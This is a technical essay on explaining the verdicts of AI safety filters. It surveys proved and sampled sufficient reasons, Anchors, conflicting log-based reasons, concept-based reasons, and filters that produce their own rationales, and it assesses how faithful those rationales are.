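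Most of the later measurements come from image classifiers. Boumazouza and colleagues used networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or traffic signs (GTSRB), and compared their method with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX. Their method computes bounds that show how much harm each pixel could do, adds these up as one would for a linear filter, and frees many pixels at once. An optional run of VeriX+ then removes any pixels that the bounds were too loose to clear. On an Apple laptop-class processor, the average reason had the following number of features and took the following time:

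| Network | VeriX+ alone | Bounds only | Bounds, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The sets in the "bounds only" column are sufficient but not necessarily minimal. Some are still smaller than the minimal reasons from VeriX+, because the two methods free pixels in different orders and so reach different reasons. The paper describes its reasons as consistently smaller, but they were larger for the fully connected sign network. A digit image has 784 pixels, so even the shortest average reason for digits covers about a seventh of the image.

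Other verifiers and networks take much longer. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues cut the average time to explain one traffic sign from 23,504 seconds to 10,235, which is still almost three hours. But every set they found was sufficient within the chosen distance. Anchors, a popular method that samples inputs, produced sets that passed the same test for at most 25% of images.

Boumazouza and colleagues also applied their method to ResNet-2B, a deeper image network from a verification competition. To their knowledge, nobody had produced proved reasons for such a complex architecture before.

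### What the restriction gives up

An unrestricted reason holds wherever its features appear, so two cases that share one must receive the same verdict. A distance-restricted reason doesn't guarantee this. If a later case matches every feature in the reason but differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ elsewhere, the proof doesn't apply and the filter may give the other verdict. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes the restriction as trading global validity for a local guarantee.

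This severely limits the reuse of stored reasons. In the digit experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Two people's handwritten sevens differ by far more than that at many pixels, so a proved reason for one would guarantee nothing about the other. Two requests for the same dangerous information are likely to differ at least as much. The guarantee is better suited to slightly altered copies of one input.

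The length of a reason also depends on $\varepsilon$. If no change within the allowed distance can flip the verdict, the minimal reason is the empty set, which doesn't explain what produced the verdict. Boumazouza and colleagues left images with empty reasons out of their averages. Because a reason may be shorter only because $\varepsilon$ is smaller, lengths are comparable only when $\varepsilon$ is the same.

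### Training a network to give its own sufficient set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by changing the network. In their method, sufficient subset training, the network has two outputs: its usual prediction, and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the proposed reason $S$. During training, the network processes each input a second time with the features in $S$ unchanged and the others replaced. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

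$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises a prediction that changes on the second pass, which pushes the network towards sufficient sets. The third penalises large sets, since otherwise the network could select everything. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ weight the last two terms.

Whether a set of features counts as sufficient depends on how training replaces the other features. Training can use a fixed blank value, draw random values, or search for the nearby values most likely to flip the prediction. When trained with this search, a digit classifier selected 1.42% of the pixels on average, and its sets passed the corresponding sufficiency test for 99.28% of images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the sets passed for 80.88% of images, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 4.7%.

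The text experiments most resemble a safety filter. They used BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a blank token replaced the other words, the network needed 29% of the text, and the prediction held for 98.05% of reviews. When random words replaced them, it needed about half the text, and the prediction held for 95.67%. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in both cases. Selecting the needed words took about a thousandth of a second, whereas Anchors took 22 seconds on average and ran out of time on a fifth of the reviews.

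These percentages come from tests on particular replacements, so they aren't proofs. A set that preserved the verdict under one random replacement might fail under another. An operator also can't use the method to explain a filter already in service, because the method requires retraining the filter, which takes about twice the usual computation or more. The film reviews do show that a text classifier of realistic size can learn to select words that usually preserve its verdict, with little loss of accuracy.

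### How far proof reaches today

No one appears to have proved a minimal reason for a verdict by a full-size language-model filter, even one that covers only nearby inputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. Even the small classifier that Na describes, which has 395 million parameters, is far larger than networks with several hundred ReLU units.

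Proofs are feasible for rule gates, decision trees and linear scores, and a deployment may include one of these alongside a language model. If a gate uses a classifier's content-safety score as a feature, a solver can prove that a high score and an external destination together force a rejection. The proof takes the score as given, so it doesn't explain why the classifier gave the message a high score.

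## What can be established when a proof is out of reach?

An operator who can't prove anything about a filter can still run it. To check whether "lethal" and "warfarin" are enough to make a language-model filter reject a message, she can generate thousands of messages containing both words, submit them and count the rejections. The count estimates the pair's precision, which is the share of the cases a reason covers on which the filter gives the predicted verdict:

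$$\text{precision}_D(S) = \Pr_{x' \sim D}\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\big)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of test cases, meaning how often the generating procedure produces each one. A sufficient reason has a precision of 100% whatever $D$ is. For any other set of features, the precision depends on $D$, which someone has to choose.

### Anchors

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). An anchor is a set of conditions that hold for the case and have a precision above a chosen level, 95% in the paper's experiments. One classifier judged "This movie is not bad" to be a positive review, and the anchor was the pair "not" and "bad". To test the pair, the method keeps both words and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings.

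The search starts with an empty set of conditions, which covers every case, and tries adding each feature in turn. Most candidates are poor, so testing them all equally would be wasteful. The method instead uses a solution to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. For each candidate, it keeps a range that probably contains the true precision. It next tests the candidate with the best average so far and whichever other candidate has the range that reaches highest, and it stops when the two ranges no longer overlap or barely overlap. The full version keeps ten candidates from one round to the next. Of those that reach the required precision, it returns the one with the greatest coverage.

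Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three types of classifier and three datasets, which covered incomes, re-arrests and loans. They computed an anchor for each case in one batch and applied it to a separate batch. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so a typical anchor applied to few other cases.

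Anchors helped people predict what a classifier would do. In a study of 26 students, those who had seen one anchor were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, depending on the task. After one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives importance scores, the range was 57.5% to 98.1%. The students with anchors also answered "I don't know" more often, because they could see when the anchor didn't apply.

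Cases close to the classifier's threshold give long anchors. For one man whom a classifier only just placed in the higher income group, the anchor had nine of twelve possible conditions. Borderline rejections by a safety filter would probably have the same problem, and users are most likely to dispute those rejections.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose an operator runs $n$ random tests of a proposed reason and the filter gives the predicted verdict every time. If the true precision is $p$, the chance of this happening is $p^n$. With a precision below 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row is less than

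$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.049$$

If 59 tests produce no counterexample, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that precision is at least 95%. To claim a precision of at least $q$ at the same confidence, the operator needs $n \ge \ln(0.05)/\ln(q)$ such tests, or roughly $3/(1-q)$.

| Precision claimed | Tests needed, with no counterexample | Wrong predictions this allows per million covered cases |
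|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 100 |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so 59 random versions of a long message support the same claim as 59 random cases for a filter with ten yes-or-no features. This is the main appeal of sampling, which also requires no access to the filter's internals.

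A single counterexample doesn't rule out 95% precision. A tester who decides beforehand to tolerate one failure needs 93 tests instead of 59. She can't run 59, see a failure and then choose a more lenient rule, because each extra chance to pass makes a bad reason more likely to pass.

Searching through many candidate reasons creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose she tests 100 candidates, all with a precision just under 95%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests, so about five will pass by luck. She can guard against this by testing the reason she picks again on fresh cases, or by running more tests on every candidate. Running 149 tests on each keeps the chance that any reason with a precision below 95% passes under 5%.

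### Probabilistic minimal reasons

Allowing a few exceptions can make reasons much shorter. A probabilistic minimal reason is a set of features with precision of at least $q$ that contains no smaller set also reaching $q$. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) applies this idea to binarized neural networks, whose internal signals take only two values. The resulting reasons were between a third and two thirds shorter than fully guaranteed ones.

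The deletion algorithm also breaks when exceptions are allowed. Its proof relied on the fact that fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, but fixing more features can lower precision.

Imagine a gate on file transfers between ten departments, one of which is the archive. Files with customer data must pass through the archive, so the gate admits them only if exactly one end of the transfer, source or destination, is the archive. It admits all files without customer data. Someone tries to copy a file with customer data from the archive to the archive, and the gate rejects the transfer. Suppose that all combinations are equally likely and that a precision of 80% is enough:

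| Features held fixed | Share of matching transfers rejected |
|---|---|
| Customer data, source, destination | 100% |
| Source, destination | 50% |
| Customer data, source | 10% |
| Customer data, destination | 10% |
| Customer data | 82% |

The deletion algorithm starts with all three features. Dropping any one lowers the precision below 80%, so the algorithm keeps all three and stops. But "contains customer data" is enough by itself, because the gate rejects 82 of the 100 possible routes for such files. To reach that single feature, the algorithm would first have to accept a pair with a precision of 10%.

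A set from which no single feature can be dropped is "locally minimal". Making sure that no smaller set works can mean checking all $2^k$ subsets of a reason with $k$ features. Finding a smallest probabilistic reason is harder still. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as prohibitive even for very simple classifiers, because each candidate requires counting how many inputs lead to each verdict.

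The difference between locally minimal and minimal reasons may matter little in practice for simple classifiers. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva cite experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the locally minimal reasons were minimal. It is unknown whether the same is true of language-model filters, since nobody can count their inputs.

### The claim holds only for the cases sampled

The word "lethal" alone is not a reason for the toy filter to reject a message. It scores exactly 4 points, which isn't above the threshold, so the message also needs "warfarin" or "dose" to be rejected.

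The measured precision of a reason depends on which messages the tester uses. If she includes "warfarin", "dose" and "dog" each with a probability of one half, the filter rejects 75% of messages containing "lethal". If she fills the rest of the message with words drawn at random from a dictionary, it rejects almost none. If she uses messages from hospital pharmacists, it rejects 98%, because 98% of their messages containing "lethal" also mention warfarin or a dose. An honest tester could therefore certify "lethal" as a reason with at least 95% precision in the hospital, while an equally honest tester would find it useless elsewhere.

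Random tests are also a poor measure of how well a reason holds up against people trying to get past the filter. A reason with 99.9% precision fails on one sampled case in a thousand, and someone with an automated script could find such a case after about a thousand attempts. Anchors did poorly on the verifier's test described earlier. That test searched for the worst nearby change, whereas Anchors measures the average over random changes, so a set of pixels can do well on Anchors' measure and still fail the test.

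### Removing a feature means replacing it with something

To test whether part of an input is enough, a tester can delete the other words, blank them out with a mask token, or replace them with random words or text from a language model. The choice affects the result. In the film-review experiments by Bassan and colleagues, the classifier needed less of the text when the other words were masked than when they were replaced with random words.

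Masking features with a neutral value, such as the average, provides a simple and repeatable test. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) defined a sufficient input subset as a smallest set of features that keeps the classifier's score above a threshold when all other features are masked. Their method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the score least. It masks every feature, even after the score falls below the threshold, because the score can recover. It then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the score passes the threshold again. After finding one subset, the method masks it and looks for another that shares no features with it. It stops when the remaining features no longer support the verdict.

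Despite the name, such a subset can be far from a sufficient reason, because the test tries only one value for each of the other features. The choice of value also matters, since replacing features with zeros affected predictions more than replacing them with averages.

The method also returns nothing if the classifier gives a fully masked input the same verdict as the original. Most safety filters presumably admit a blank message, so the method could explain their rejections but rarely their admissions.

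More realistic replacements also have weaknesses. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept some patches of a photograph and laid another photograph over the rest. A network still classified the image as a beagle when the dog's head appeared underwater or on a human body. They acknowledge that these images are unrealistic and can't be used to compare explanations of different images. A language model would write more natural text around a few fixed words, but the result would depend on what the model tends to write. Given "lethal" and "warfarin", it might write mostly about poisoning and seldom about veterinary care.

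### Meaningless fragments that keep the verdict

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions and sentences, starting with the least important, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. It still gave the right answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

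Inputs this short were typical. The average was 2.3 words in reading comprehension, 2.3 in answering questions about images, and 1.5 in judging whether one sentence follows from another. People's reading comprehension score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 when they saw the shortened question, and in most of the tasks they hardly preferred the model's fragments to those left by removing words at random. The models still had the rest of their input, though, such as the whole paragraph about Tesla, so they weren't relying on "did" alone.

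*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found a similar result for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes, such as birds and trucks. On average, less than 5% of a picture's pixels were enough to keep a network at least 99% confident, though to a person those pixels look like scattered dots. The networks were slightly more confident, on average, when given only the best 5% of the pixels than when given the whole picture.

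These results could reflect a problem with the models or with the method. The method may be at fault because nobody trained these models on fragments, so their behaviour on "did" may show only how they handle strange inputs, rather than how they answered the original question.

Feng and colleagues blame the models, because neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. A person who saw only "did" would be unsure, and a good model should be too. To test this, they trained the models further to be as uncertain as possible on the fragments. The question about Tesla then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average shortened question in reading comprehension grew to 5 words. Training on randomly shortened questions didn't have this effect. Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed after the training on fragments.

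This shows that a model can learn to handle fragments more sensibly, but not which words the model relied on when it had the whole question, so the objection still applies.

Carter, Jain and colleagues gave a better answer by training new networks on only the surviving 5% of pixels. These networks classified equally sparse test images almost as well as ordinary networks classify full ones, so the fragments contain real information about the class, even if people can't see it. They compare this to a skin-cancer classifier that learned to look for rulers, because dermatologists had placed them beside moles they already suspected.

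The positions of the kept pixels might still reveal the network's answer on their own, because the network selected them after it had processed the whole picture. The fragments were also specific to the network that produced them. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second with the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

None of these models was a safety filter, but a filter's operator could settle the question in a particular case by putting the fragment back into ordinary text. Suppose masking reduces a rejected message to the word "did". The filter rejects "did" surrounded by blanks, which is a fault the operator would want to know about. But if the filter admits nearly every ordinary message that contains "did", the word has a precision close to zero on real traffic, and storing it as a reason would wrongly predict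 that those messages will be rejected.

### Two reasons that contradict each other

Many operators have a log of past verdicts and might prefer to extract reasons from it. A set of features then counts as a reason if every logged case that matches it received the same verdict. This is easy to check, but the resulting reasons can conflict.

Take a log with four messages:

| Message | Credentials | Sender in security team | External | Verdict |
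|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Admit |
| 3 | No | No | No | Admit |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Reject |

The only minimal reason for rejecting message 1 is that it contains credentials, because the other two facts about it, alone or together, also fit message 3, which the filter admitted. The only minimal reason for admitting message 2 is that the sender is in the security team, because the other two facts about it also fit message 4, which the filter rejected. If someone in the security team then sends a password, the first reason predicts rejection and the second predicts admission.

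True sufficient reasons can't conflict like this, since a case that matched both would need both verdicts. The conflict can arise in the log because no logged message has both features.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim, in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, proved that extracting minimal reasons from only some of the possible cases can't guarantee consistency, and they note that Anchors and LIME have the same defect. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, went further. They proved that no method working from a sample can always satisfy these four requirements together:

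1. It gives at least one reason for every case in the sample.
2. Each reason consists of features of the case it explains.
3. No reason contains a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
4. No two reasons for different verdicts can apply to the same case.

The four-message log is enough to prove it, because the first three requirements force the method to give "credentials" for message 1 and "security team" for message 2, and this pair violates the fourth requirement.

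A method has to give up one of these requirements. Some earlier methods gave up the first and returned no reason for certain cases. Amgoud and colleagues prefer to give up the third and accept longer reasons. One of their methods keeps only the reasons that conflict with no other possible reason from the sample. They tried it on a well-known dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. The ordinary minimal reason for classing an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and the reason for classing a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. These reasons conflict because an imaginary animal that gave milk and had feathers would be classed as both. The consistent reason they found for the antelope had 14 features, including four legs, a tail and no venom, so it would apply to few animals besides antelopes.

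Their other method fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every case in the sample, then computes reasons from the tree. The method is fast, and the reasons never conflict because they are true sufficient reasons for a single function. But many different trees fit the same sample, and the reasons are guaranteed to hold only for the chosen tree. An operator who used this method on a filter would get consistent reasons that might not hold for the filter on cases outside the sample.

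Ribeiro and colleagues expected conflicts between anchors to be rare, because anchors are precise. There is some mathematics behind this. Suppose a reason $A$ for rejection and a reason $B$ for admission both have a precision of at least 95% on the same distribution. On every case that matches both, one of them is wrong, so

$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \le 0.05\,\Pr(A) + 0.05\,\Pr(B)$$

If each covers 10% of cases, they can overlap on at most 1%. But Anchors tests each reason on variations of the case it came from. The precision of two anchors may therefore have been measured on quite different distributions, so the bound doesn't apply.

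If a conflict comes up, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user and perhaps demanding higher precision. Higher precision wouldn't help with the four-message log, where both reasons are right every time. An operator who can still run the filter can do better by submitting a password from the security team and checking whether the filter admits or rejects it. The result refutes one of the two reasons, and she can lengthen that reason or discard it. She can repeat this for every conflicting pair she finds, though she will still know only about the cases she has tried.

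### Reasons stated in concepts

Words are often poor units for expressing a reason. A good filter should treat "What dose of warfarin is lethal?" and "How much rat bait would kill someone?" alike, but a reason made of words from the first question wouldn't match the second. A reason such as "mentions a poison and asks for an amount" would cover both. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) extends the idea of a sufficient set to concepts in vision models.

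To do this for text, one first has to find concepts in a model's activations. A common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations $\psi$ from a few recurring patterns:

$$\psi = \sum_j a_j v_j + r$$

Each $v_j$ is a pattern, $a_j$ is its strength at this point in the text, and $r$ is what the patterns don't capture. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They can then use the strengths as features and search for a small set of them that keeps the verdict the same when the others change.

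The search is easy for a linear probe with weights $W$ and a constant $b$. Its score before conversion to a probability is

$$W^\top \psi + b = \sum_j a_j\,(W^\top v_j) + W^\top r + b$$

Each concept therefore adds or subtracts points, as each word did in the toy filter. Suppose "poison" adds 3 points, "asks for an amount" and "killing" add 2 each, everything else adds nothing, and the probe rejects scores above 4. The total is 7. If "poison" and "asks for an amount" stay fixed, removing "killing" lowers the score only to 5, so those two concepts are enough for a rejection. If only "poison" stays fixed, the score can fall to 3, so "poison" alone is not enough. The sorting method used for words also finds the smallest set of concepts that guarantees a rejection.

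A reason stated in concepts depends on more assumptions than a reason stated in words. A concept's name is a person's interpretation of a pattern, so a pattern called "poison" may also respond to detective stories. The remainder $r$ may contain part of what decided the verdict. Setting a concept to zero can create activations that no text would produce, just as masking words can create unnatural text. To check whether the reason applies to a new message, the operator also has to run the guarded model on that message and extract the concepts.

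No published work appears to compute minimal reasons for a safety filter's decisions in terms of concepts. A linear probe would be the easiest place to start, because once the concepts are available, finding a minimal reason requires little more than sorting a list.

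## Can a filter state its own reasons?

Explaining a single verdict by testing the filter from outside can take thousands of runs. A filter that gave a reason with each verdict would save that work, and researchers published several such filters in 2026. Some mark the words that make a request unsafe, others write out an argument, and a few do both. These outputs are rationales, so they may not reflect what produced the verdict.

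### Marking the unsafe words

LEG, a filter that Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, describe, gives a verdict on a request and marks words in it at the same time. An encoder (a language model that reads text but doesn't write any) turns each token $i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$. Two small classifiers, called heads, use these lists:

$$\text{verdict} = g\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big), \qquad \text{mark}_i = m(h_i)$$

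The verdict head $g$ uses a weighted average of all the tokens, with learned weights $\alpha_i$. The marking head $m$ labels each token safe or unsafe. Because the heads share an encoder, they probably respond to similar things. But $g$ doesn't use the labels from $m$, so the verdict could depend on tokens that $m$ labels safe.

To train the marking head, Islam and Surdeanu needed requests with the unsafe words marked, but existing datasets have labels only for whole requests. They got the marks from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Because language models tend to give answers that agree with the premise of a question, the researchers asked about each request twice, once why it is considered safe and once why it is considered unsafe. They kept the marks only if the model gave the correct label both times, which meant contradicting the premise of one question, and only for words that appeared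 in both answers. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the answers shared "hack" and "steal personal data". Between 66% and 86% of the requests in each dataset passed this check.

A human expert who marked 150 of the requests agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends. GPT-4o-mini often marked "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone".

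LEG therefore learns to mark the words that GPT-4o-mini would pick. GPT-4o-mini had no access to LEG's verdicts, so matching its marks shows that LEG's rationales are plausible and doesn't show that they are faithful. This affects one of the paper's main comparisons, which uses F1, a score from 0 to 100:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For marks, $TP$ counts the unsafe words that the filter marked, $FP$ the safe words it marked, and $FN$ the unsafe words it missed. The largest version of LEG scored 79.6 on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, compared with 31.7 for LIME and 45.9 for SHAP, another method that gives importance scores. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that methods applied after training are less effective. But LIME and SHAP estimate which words a classifier used, while the score measures agreement with the words that GPT-4o-mini chose, so their low scores might mean that the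 classifier relied on other words.

Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG on datasets it hadn't trained on. The table gives F1 for the verdicts, then for the marks, of the largest version:

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.5 / 79.6 | 79.0 / 66.7 | 70.0 / 63.2 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 / 76.9 | 87.7 / 75.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
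| ToxicChat | 78.0 / 52.8 | 67.5 / 38.1 | 78.6 / 66.0 |

The verdicts hold up fairly well for a model with 304 million parameters, but the marks can decline much more. When the version trained on ToxicChat was tested on WildGuardMix, its score for verdicts fell 11 points and its score for marks fell 28. An operator who checked only the verdicts would miss the larger drop.

To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the words that LEG had marked most confidently and ran the filter again. On AEGIS2.0, the F1 of the filter's verdicts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, and to 37.8 with three. They take this to confirm that the marks are faithful. But on WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7, so the filter must still have rejected most of what it had rejected before.

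The experiment also has no control. The researchers didn't mask the same number of unmarked words, so some of the drop could come from damaging the text. They also didn't mask words that another model had picked. Removing "hack" and "steal personal data" from the request above leaves hardly anything harmful, so any competent filter should become less likely to reject it. The drop shows that masking these words affects the verdict, but not that they are why LEG rejected the request.

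### Weighing a safe and an unsafe reading

A single word is a poor explanation when the danger of a request depends on how one reads it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a filter built from a model with 8 billion parameters. ARBITER writes the best case that a request is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. It next names the winning side and outputs a verdict, with a list of phrases from the request if the verdict is "unsafe". Each case is at most 24 tokens long, and the comparison is at most 40.

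Two people read ARBITER's reasoning for 200 requests from AEGIS2.0. The side it named as the winner matched its verdict 99.5% of the time, but the conclusion of its written comparison matched the verdict only about 85% of the time and was correct about 80% of the time. On the full test set, the verdicts were correct for about 86% of both safe and unsafe requests, so they appear to be more accurate than the reasoning meant to lead to them. The 40-token limit may explain part of the mismatch, since it could cut off a comparison before its conclusion.

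The training method may also contribute. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so long passages of reasoning count for far more than the one or two tokens of the verdict. Islam and colleagues averaged the errors within each part of the output, then gave the verdict and the cited phrases ten times the weight of the reasoning. This made the verdicts more accurate, but it penalized errors in the reasoning less.

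They also took requests that ARBITER had correctly rejected and deleted all the phrases it had cited. The average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.19 for the model trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, but only to 0.56 for the model trained and tested on WildGuardMix. That average still favoured rejection, so either the remaining text contained other reasons to reject the requests, or the cited phrases weren't what mattered most.

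### Rebuilding the reasoning afterwards

Writing the two cases and the comparison takes time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-GUARD, which replaces them with 32 extra positions in the input, eight for each case and sixteen for the comparison. The model processes them in one pass and gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. It took about half a second per request when handling one at a time, while ARBITER took almost ten seconds. If someone asks for the reasoning, a separate set of trained weights turns the internal states into text.

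The researchers trained those weights to reproduce what ARBITER had written about the same requests. One person compared 100 rebuilt texts with ARBITER's originals and found that all three parts kept their meaning in 72 of them. The rebuilt comparison matched LR-GUARD's verdict in 85.

This measures how well LR-GUARD copies ARBITER, whose own reasoning conflicted with its verdicts about 15% of the time. Even a perfect copy would show only what ARBITER, a different model, would have written.

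Islam and colleagues got more direct evidence by replacing the internal states at the 32 positions with those from another request of similar length. States from a request with the opposite label generally made the model less confident in the right verdict, so the positions do influence the outcome. States from a request with the same label made it more confident on average. An argument about one request should be less useful for judging another, so the positions may hold little more than "this looks unsafe". The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers took replacement states only from requests that the model had classified correctly.

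### Does written reasoning change the verdict?

Many reasoning filters write an argument before giving a verdict. Na tested whether the argument leads to the verdict by training the same language model, Llama-3.2-1B (1.24 billion parameters), in two ways. One version learned to write its reasoning and then a verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Both used the same 127,465 examples and training schedule. Averaged over three types of task from 13 public test sets, F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it.

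A difference of 0.07 is well within the variation between training runs. Reasoning lowered the F1 of T5-base, an older and smaller model, from 80.02 to 72.97, but Na puts less weight on this result because models of that design are known to have trouble generating verdicts as text.

The model generates its reasoning from the request, so the reasoning can't add information about the request, but in theory it could still have made the answer easier to work out, as written working does in arithmetic. Na argues that this doesn't happen here because the model settles on a verdict before it writes the reasoning, and offers two pieces of evidence.

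Na had the model write its reasoning several times for each request and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict for only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe on the model's internal state at the moment of the verdict and applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the request was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

Neither result proves that the reasoning had no effect on the verdict. Someone who does the same sum five times should get the same answer each time, even though the working produces the answer. The probe result is harder to explain away, but the probe may have detected how harmful the subject sounded, which wouldn't change as the model wrote. A more direct test would be to replace the model's argument with one for the opposite verdict and check whether the verdict changed, but Na doesn't report one.

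The comparison also covers only one kind of training on small models, and Na suggests that current test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help. In one classifier, a straight-line boundary in the internal states was enough to separate most harmful requests from harmless ones. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that have several steps or require looking something up. The models also had no written policy to read, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard has to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. Results from a model with 1.24 billion parameters therefore don't show that reasoning is useless in a much larger filter applying a policy it wasn't trained on.

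Na still sees some value in reasoning that doesn't affect the verdict, because an operator can audit it. How much value depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can judge the written argument on its merits to learn whether the policy offers any ground for a rejection, but needs a faithful explanation to learn what the filter responded to.

### The case for reasoning filters

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) accept that a filter's reasoning often doesn't support its verdict, but they treat this as a fault to repair. Some filters describe a harmful intention in their reasoning and then admit the request. Others reject a request after giving an argument that doesn't justify rejection.

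Their remedy starts with a teacher model, which receives a policy, a request and the correct verdict, and writes an argument connecting them. Automated judges then score two things: whether the argument applies the policy correctly ($S_{\text{pg}}$) and whether the verdict follows from it ($S_{\text{de}}$). The researchers combine the scores, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight, and train the filter only on examples with a high total:

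$$S_{\text{pec}} = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1 - \lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

In a further stage, they find the parts of the network most involved in writing the argument and in giving the verdict. They then train the filter to keep the relationship between these parts close to what it is in the consistent examples.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter filter averaged an F1 of 81.6 on requests and 81.7 on responses. The best filters in the comparison that didn't write out their reasoning scored 77.7 and 78.7. But these filters also differ in their underlying models and training data, and none of the paper's main comparisons includes the same model trained to give only a verdict. F1 was also lower in cases with less consistent reasoning. Inconsistency could cause the mistakes, or difficult requests could equally cause both.

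ARBITER's experiments provide part of the missing comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, adding a simple passage of reasoning lowered the F1 of the verdicts in all nine combinations of training and test data. In one, it fell from 81.3 to 52.6. The full method, with two competing cases and reweighted training, beat the version without reasoning in eight of the nine. But Islam and colleagues didn't apply the reweighted training to a model without reasoning, so the new weights, rather than the reasoning, could account for much of the gain.

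Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien found in 2025 that reasoning can help filters learn from fewer examples and handle new data better. Reasoning increased response time by 171%, or by 35% when they limited it to one sentence.

Even if reasoning does improve verdicts, a high consistency score wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful. A filter that decided first and then always wrote a matching justification would get a perfect score for whether its verdict follows from its argument. Wang and colleagues come closer to addressing faithfulness by training the internal connection between argument and verdict. But their evidence that this training stage works internally is an improvement in much the same internal measure that it targets.

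### Reasons based on things that aren't there

A written reason can also misdescribe the input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, studied filters that judge images with text, using four collections of memes. They broke each rationale into small factual claims about the picture, such as what objects it shows and how they relate, and used an automated verifier to check each claim against the image.

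Between 19% and 44% of the claims in an average rationale had no support in the picture, across two sizes of one vision model and various ways of producing rationales. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was no more reliable than the one with 7 billion. Letting the filter crop or zoom in on the image didn't consistently help either. These rates depend on the verifier, which can make mistakes.

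More accurate filters didn't necessarily give better-supported reasons. On one dataset, a multi-step method raised the larger model's accuracy from 60.5% to 72.6%, while the share of supported claims in its reasons fell from 69.1% to 59.1%.

The researchers then took only the rationales whose claims about the picture were all correct and checked whether they described the harm correctly. They measured how often a filter invented a harm in a benign meme, how often it overlooked a real one, and how often it rightly flagged a meme but for the wrong harm. The average of these three rates ranged from about 11% to 38%, depending on the method, model and dataset. In the first two cases the verdict is also wrong, so the average partly measures the filter's accuracy. The third case is more worrying for anyone who wants to reuse the reasons, because the wrong reason can't be detected from the correct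 verdict.

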